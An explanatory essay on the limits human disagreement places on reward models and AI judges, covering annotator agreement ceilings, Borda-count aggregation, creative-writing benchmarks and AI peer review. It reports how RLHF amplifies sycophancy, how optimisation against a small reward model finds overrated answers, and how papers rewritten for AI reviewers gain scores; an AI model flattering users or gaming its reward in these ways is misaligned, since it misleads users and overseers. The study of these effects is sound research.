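When two people agree on 75% of pairs, the limit on how often a system can match one person's choice depends on how the disagreement is spread. The limit is 75% if people are unanimous about half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if every pair splits about 85 to 15. Real preferences probably fall somewhere between. If two judges' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.34, the judges agree on 61% of pairs, and the square-root result for essay-scoring programs puts the limit at 70%.

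The limit also depends on what the test counts as the right answer. Suppose the test uses the majority vote of five people instead of one person's choice. If people split 85 to 15 on every pair, the limit rises from 85% to 97%, because a majority of five rarely goes against the more popular choice. If people split evenly on half the pairs and agree on the rest, the limit stays at 75% however many people vote.

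In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated designs such as posters and logos. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1%, and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers from the same panel therefore agreed 58% of the time, and the limit on accuracy in predicting one designer's choice is between 58% and 70%.

Zhu and colleagues give a higher ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of votes on the winning side. But the winning side always has at least three of the five votes, so designers who voted by coin toss would have scored 69%. The measure was meant to compare each designer with the majority of the other four, but it also counts the designer's own vote. Excluding that vote and counting a 2–2 tie as half right lowers the 74% to 60% and the coin-toss score to 50%.

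### Agreement is a poor ceiling

Researchers have often treated the agreement between two annotators as the most a system could achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that this holds at least approximately. The inequality above shows that the limit is at least as high as this agreement, which a good system can exceed.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, with some randomness, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new items, the model's kappa with an annotator was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. When the annotators had different thresholds for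 a positive label, the model learned a threshold in between, and its advantage grew. The model could lose this advantage if it lacked information that the annotators used.

A system can predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices do. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) asked people to choose between safe and risky payoffs, then repeated each question a week or two later. The median kappa between a person's two answers was 0.25. In data from an earlier forecasting contest, a simple model's predictions had matched people's choices with kappas of 0.43 and 0.51.

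Sifar and Srivastava suspect that the model overfit, or adapted too closely to the contest's data. They may be right, since the same model reached only 0.23 on their own data. But even without overfitting, a model can in principle predict a person's choices better than that person's earlier choices do, for the same reason that an essay-scoring program can beat a second reader. If people choose both options about equally often and their repeat kappa is 0.25, a predictor can reach up to 0.50.

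### What more data can fix

A system that favours the majority's choice on every pair has fully learned what most people prefer. If every pair splits 85 to 15, it will still appear wrong 15% of the time when tested against one person's choices. More training data can't remove that 15%, but it can help a system learn the majority's choice from noisy individual choices.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks can reach the best possible classifier even if many of their training labels are wrong. With two options, this holds as long as the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, but it may take a great deal of data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 random labels added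 for every correct one, still recognised more than 90% of new digits. The network needed more examples as the proportion of correct labels fell.

The number of votes needed to identify the majority's choice rises steeply as opinion gets closer to an even split. If people split 85 to 15, five votes identify it 97% of the time. If they split 55 to 45, it takes roughly 350 votes to reach the same accuracy. A reward model doesn't need all those votes on a single pair, because it also learns from similar pairs, but close comparisons still require far more data than clear ones.

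Systems can become better than the people they learn from. *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that outperformed the players whose games they were trained on. A model that always plays its most likely move in effect takes a majority vote of those players, so the others outvote one player's blunder. But *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this works only if the players' errors are uncorrelated.

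Noise can also mislead a reward model if it affects some answers more than others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training on comparisons ranks answers by their average value to people if the noise follows the same pattern for every answer, but may not otherwise. An answer that most readers find slightly worse than another, but a few find brilliant, could have the higher average value and still lose most of the comparisons between them.

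More data doesn't correct a bias that annotators share, because the reward model learns the bias as if it were quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Even assuming unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, if annotators favour agreeable answers, the reward model does too, and training the chatbot strengthens the bias.

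Suppose 55% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it. The agreeable answer then scores 0.20 points higher. If the chatbot originally agreed with such mistakes 20% of the time, training with a β of 10 would raise that to 65%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated more answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Some of the reward models may have failed to identify the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from annotators' bias.

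### When people want different things

A single reward model averages out occasion noise, which loses nothing, but it also averages out individual taste. Suppose 40 of 100 people like short answers best and long ones least, 40 have the opposite order, and 20 like medium-length answers best. A medium answer beats either a short or a long one 60–40, so it gets the highest score even though only 20 people like it best. Any single answer is a compromise here, while a system that knew each person's taste could give all 100 the length they like best.

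Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training compromises between conflicting preferences by ranking answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs of answers are compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices as well as it can, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

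*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. If a test used all three pairs equally often, the best possible accuracy would be 73%, but this reward model would reach only 67%. Unlimited data wouldn't close the gap, because the model already fits the choices as well as it can.

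*Jackpot!* presents red's victory as counterintuitive, but it can be defended because nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics object that it favours bland answers.

The influence of green, which nobody likes best, is harder to defend. Without green, blue would beat red 3–2, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer happened to include. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which looks like a purely technical decision but also affects the ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, this method ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so it would put blue first.

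Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count, because one network has to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and 20% find it very useful, worth +20. Including it has an average value of +3.2, but 80% of students prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to people with the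 most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Researchers disagree about how much this can reduce average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the best possible average satisfaction with what standard training achieves in the worst case. The ratio gets worse as people more consistently choose the answer they prefer, because a little randomness reveals how strong preferences are: someone who only slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse training that caps the reward, and in their title they describe the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Worst-case results are also weak evidence of how much typical users lose.

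Pooling annotators' choices can cause problems even when they have the same tastes, if they follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer on 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25% for one trained on both. When they had a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of the range, that 25% fell to 13%.

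### Telling noise from taste

If half of people choose A and half choose B, they may all be undecided, they may belong to two camps with firm and opposite views, or they may have had no preference but had to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous choices can distinguish these cases. Letting annotators decline to choose would show how many have no preference. Asking the same annotator again would separate noise from taste, as pouring a judge the same wine twice does.

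The gap between repeatability and agreement determines how much a system could gain by knowing whose choice it is predicting. If scores follow bell curves, Ashton's averages for wine judges and for the least reliable professions convert to the following rates:

| | Two judges agree | One judge repeats a choice | Limit if the system doesn't know the judge | Limit if it knows the judge's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
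| Wine judges | 61% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Least reliable professions | 62% | 75% | 71% | 82% |

Agreement is almost the same in the two rows, but learning each judge's taste would raise the limit by about 11 percentage points for the professions and only five for wine. A developer that has only one anonymous choice from each annotator couldn't tell which row was closer to its data, so it wouldn't know whether a personalised system was worth building.

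## How close do AI systems come to that limit?

On general preference data, language models now match people's choices at least as well as people match each other. On creative writing, results in 2025 tests ranged from worse than a coin toss to about 80%. In scoring research papers, the best systems are about as useful as one extra reviewer.

### How often people choose the same answer

In OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), two of the company's researchers preferred the same summary 73% of the time. Contractors who compared chatbot answers for OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) also agreed with each other 73% of the time. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

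If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the limit for a system that doesn't know who is choosing is between 73% and 84%. OpenAI's 2022 reward model correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors who supplied its training data and 70% of those made by other contractors, both just below that range.

Agreement in recent datasets is a little higher. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled a set of comparisons without AI tools and matched the original human labels 76% to 81% of the time.

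Developers now write clearer instructions and often drop the pairs people disagree about, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators have become more consistent. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each pair by a written criterion and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. But the researchers threw out 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students couldn't agree.

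Language models do very well on data like this. In *TaP*, a model and a person mostly agreed around 80% of the time. The best pairing reached 90%, which is about as high as the limit can be when people agree on 80% of pairs. That figure is the best of several results on a small sample, so it is biased slightly upward. The models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

People are less consistent when the differences are subtle. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two personalised answers they would rather receive, and asked ten of them again three days later. The ten chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 59% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer "slightly better" and in 74% of the rest.

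If people repeat 68% of their choices, even a system that knew each person's tastes perfectly could match only 68% to 80% of them. The researchers tested their models only on pairs in which one answer was rated "much better". This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it leaves out the pairs on which any system would do worst.

Removing a few careless annotators probably wouldn't solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a single theme and found no separate group of bad annotators. Inconsistency rose gradually from the most consistent annotator to the least.

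### Experts and ordinary readers

Expertise makes a large difference to judgments of literary style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, written by three AI models and by students and graduates of top US creative-writing programmes. The judges were 28 readers from those programmes and 516 college-educated general readers, who didn't know which passages were human and which were AI.

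Trained readers agreed with each other about writing quality far more (kappa 0.41) than general readers did (kappa 0.08, barely more than chance). Based on a rough conversion of the published odds, trained readers preferred the AI's passage about 27% of the time, and general readers preferred it about 57% of the time.

| Who chose | Pairs on which two people agree | Limit on a system's accuracy |
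|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | 63% | 63% to 75% |
| OpenAI contractors, 2022 | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| *TaP* annotators, 2025 | about 80% | 80% to 89% |
| Trained readers, writing quality | about 70% | 70% to 82% |
| General readers, writing quality | about 54% | 54% to 64% |

(The last two rows convert kappa to agreement by assuming that readers choose the first and second passage equally often.)

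A system that predicted general readers' choices with 60% accuracy could therefore be close to the best possible score, while the same accuracy would be poor for trained readers. A developer who combined the two groups' choices would also average opposite preferences.

Even a yes-or-no question about style can produce little agreement. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which people labelled texts as "slop" (bad, formulaic AI writing) or not slop. The kappas between pairs of labellers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29.

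### Judging creative writing

Reward models that do well on ordinary tests can judge prose badly. Skywork, for example, scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test that includes many answers with factual errors or safety problems. It scored 60.5% on the writing benchmark in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025).

Three benchmarks from 2025 tested this more widely:

| Benchmark | What decides the better text | Best general model | Best specialised model |
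|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | at least two of three trained annotators | 69% | 82% |
| Writing Quality benchmark | mostly expert judgments | 64% | 74% |

In the first, *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories that people had written for the same Reddit prompt, and counted the story with clearly more votes as better. They balanced the pairs for length, because longer stories had won 65% of the time. Votes combine many readers' opinions and they left out close contests, so the limit here should be well above the limit for one ordinary reader.

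Fein and colleagues then had two OpenAI models write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to compare the story their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. People chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. The highest and lowest of 64 scores should be nearly five standard deviations apart, so by a rough calculation the score had a correlation of only about 0.06 with one reader's opinion. The stories may have been too alike for readers to have strong preferences, but the model's 78% result on Reddit stories clearly didn't carry over to these.

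*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, without obvious errors. On average, four standard reward models picked the text people preferred in 52.7% of pairs, and 14 general language models did so in 53.9%. The paper contrasts these results with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but only one of the three such models scored that high, and only in English. The three averaged about 65% across both languages.

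Other claims in the paper are doubtful too. It describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. Two reward models have the same English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper also reports that scores vary widely between genres, from 18% to 82%, but both extremes are for Chinese poetry, where nearly all the percentages fit a sample of just 11 pairs. With a sample that small, 18% and 82% may mean that one model got two pairs right and another got nine.

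The Writing Quality benchmark combines five datasets. The best-scoring model was trained on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, on the assumption that the edited version was better. It averaged 74%, but that includes a nearly perfect score on one dataset that compares human writing with AI imitations. A program that only detects AI text scored 100% there, so the task hardly requires taste. Without that dataset, the model's average falls to 68%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's o3. No model scored above 60% on the part that crowdworkers judged.

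Neither LitBench nor WritingPreferenceBench reports how often two people agree on its pairs, so we don't know exactly how far the scores are from the limit. If the limit for expert judgments is 70% to 82%, as the trained readers' kappa suggests, the better specialised models aren't far from it. But all three benchmarks used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the training that turns language models into assistants. It compared models before and after this training. When the models were asked which of two stories was more creative, every assistant version failed a basic competence check that the earlier versions had passed.

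AI judges also do worst where people disagree most. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores for open-ended answers correlated at 0.33 with the average human score, and the correlation fell to about zero for the most disputed answers. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the models judge those answers badly, because when people disagree completely about a set of answers, their average scores reflect little more than who happened to be asked.

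### Scoring research papers

AI reviewers agree with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, which is still below the limit. As with essay-scoring programs, the highest correlation an AI can reach with one human reviewer is the square root of the correlation between two human reviewers. That square root is also the correlation between one reviewer's scores and the opinion that reviewers share.

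| | Two human reviewers | AI and one human | Highest possible for AI and one human | AI and reviewers' shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ng, ICLR 2025 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, ICLR 2026 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Jiang and Ng describe their system as approaching human-level performance. On this measure it matched one reviewer, though the comparison is rough because there were only 147 test papers. The other system was slightly worse than one reviewer, and neither was near the limit.

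How closely AI scores match human scores depends heavily on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, and another's at about zero. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7 at several conferences, but they were generally lower, and sometimes near zero, within the accepted or rejected group alone. Much of that drop occurs because scores within each group cover a narrower range, which usually lowers correlations.

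The results are similar for accept-or-reject decisions. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer and compared its balanced accuracy with that of the 2021 NeurIPS committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. The automated reviewer scored 0.66 on papers from after its training data ended, the same as one NeurIPS committee predicting another's decisions.

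The two made very different mistakes, though. The program would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for a NeurIPS committee. It missed far fewer good papers, but a conference that used it unchanged would accept many more papers overall.

### AI reviews at real conferences

For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors.

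They also thought the AI reviews contained more nitpicking and more technical errors. Nearly half of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

In 2025, ICLR tried a more modest approach by having an AI system suggest improvements to randomly chosen human reviews. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025), 26.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews.

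Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the researchers had told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer who lists only their best points will do better on this measure. The AI reviewers also repeated each other more than people did, with 21% of their criticisms overlapping, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

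King and Worthington (October 2026) reach an even stronger conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of the judges was ChatGPT, which may favour reviews that resemble its own, and that the former editors who also judged hadn't read the papers closely. Li found about 20 studies of AI reviews, but none tested them in a normal review cycle, in which authors have to answer every point.

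Both could be right, because a review can be better written and better argued than others and still miss what matters most in a paper. Having specialists check individual criticisms, as Kim and colleagues did, tests for this better than asking people which review they prefer.

### Predicting disagreement

Most reward models give each answer a single score. Some researchers instead predict an average and a spread, so that an answer people disagree about gets a wide spread. If opinions of each answer follow a bell curve, then

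chance that A beats B = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Suppose A's average is one point higher. If both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time, but if both are 2, it wins only 64% of the time.

The most likely winner is still A in both cases, so predicting the spread can't raise the limit on accuracy. It can, however, bring the stated chances closer to the true ones and help a developer avoid divisive answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests models that predict the spread on four datasets in which each comparison has several judgments.

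Only information about who is choosing can raise the limit. The repeat rate of 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is close to the 67% calculated earlier for wine judges. For those judges, knowing each one's taste would raise the limit from 70% to about 75%. If people choosing between chatbot answers differ from each other as much as wine judges do, a perfect personalised model would gain about five percentage points. A real one would gain less, because it has to learn each person's taste from a few inconsistent choices.

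### Will noisy judgment slow AI down?

Fein and colleagues argue that AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, and that creative writing has no such check. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that there may be a limit to how well current methods can do on matters of taste.

Noise in a judge's scores means a system needs more attempts to improve by the same amount. Suppose a system writes 20 drafts whose quality follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the best. A perfect judge's choice would be 1.87 standard deviations above average. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with quality would get half that gain, which a perfect judge could get from three or four drafts. Even with the noisy judge, the gain would keep growing as the system wrote more drafts.

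Things can go wrong when the judge's errors aren't random. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a system optimised a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the system simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed

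gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and is gone by the time *d* reaches twice that. Beyond a certain point, the system mostly finds answers that the small model overrates.

Peer review has a mild version of this problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review* had a language model rewrite papers in response to AI reviews, without any new research. The AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, and the papers became more alike.

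A little optimisation can still be useful. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu generated 20 edited versions of each AI draft and used their reward model to choose one. Nine professional writers gave that edit an average rank of 1.58 out of three, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the original draft.

People who expect fast progress can point to averaging readers' judgments as an inexpensive way to reduce noise. If every pair divided opinion to the same degree, seven trained readers together would identify their group's majority choice about 97% of the time, but it would take about 40 general readers to identify theirs as often. Panels of these sizes are affordable for a few thousand comparisons, but averaging wouldn't reconcile the two groups.

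Averaging AI judges' scores is even cheaper but less effective, because the judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review*, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Given a correlation of 0.18 between two human reviewers, the average score of an unlimited panel of AI reviewers would correlate with human reviewers' shared opinion at about 0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.18), or 0.51. The average of two human reviewers' scores would correlate with it slightly better, at 0.55.

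Researchers can also test judgments against later outcomes. *APRES* (2026) searches for the review criteria whose scores best predict a paper's citations after 12 months. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews with citations and acceptance decisions, and the best system put 83% of pairs of papers in the right order. That figure depends heavily on how different the paired papers are, and the model's training data may have shown which papers became famous. Acceptance decisions are themselves human judgments, and citations, which are more independent, take a year or more to accumulate.

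Using detailed criteria is quicker. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories, with a strong language model scoring each story on a long list of qualities. This method was chosen partly because an ordinary reward model can become less reliable as the writing moves away from the examples it learned from. A list can still leave out qualities that readers value, as scoring guides for essays sometimes do, and a system that optimises the list will then neglect those qualities. Asking the judge to reason first isn't a reliable fix either, since it lowered accuracy in LitBench from 78% to 72%.

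The best evidence against a slowdown comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Trained readers, who had preferred human passages by a wide margin, now preferred the AI's writing about 58% of the time, and general readers preferred it about 70%. The extra training used no preference judgments and cost a median of $81 per author.

The human competitors were talented writers imitating the famous authors, not the authors themselves, and the passages were at most 450 words long. The process also still relied on human judgment, because publishers, critics and prize juries had effectively chosen the list of authors through decades of many noisy opinions.
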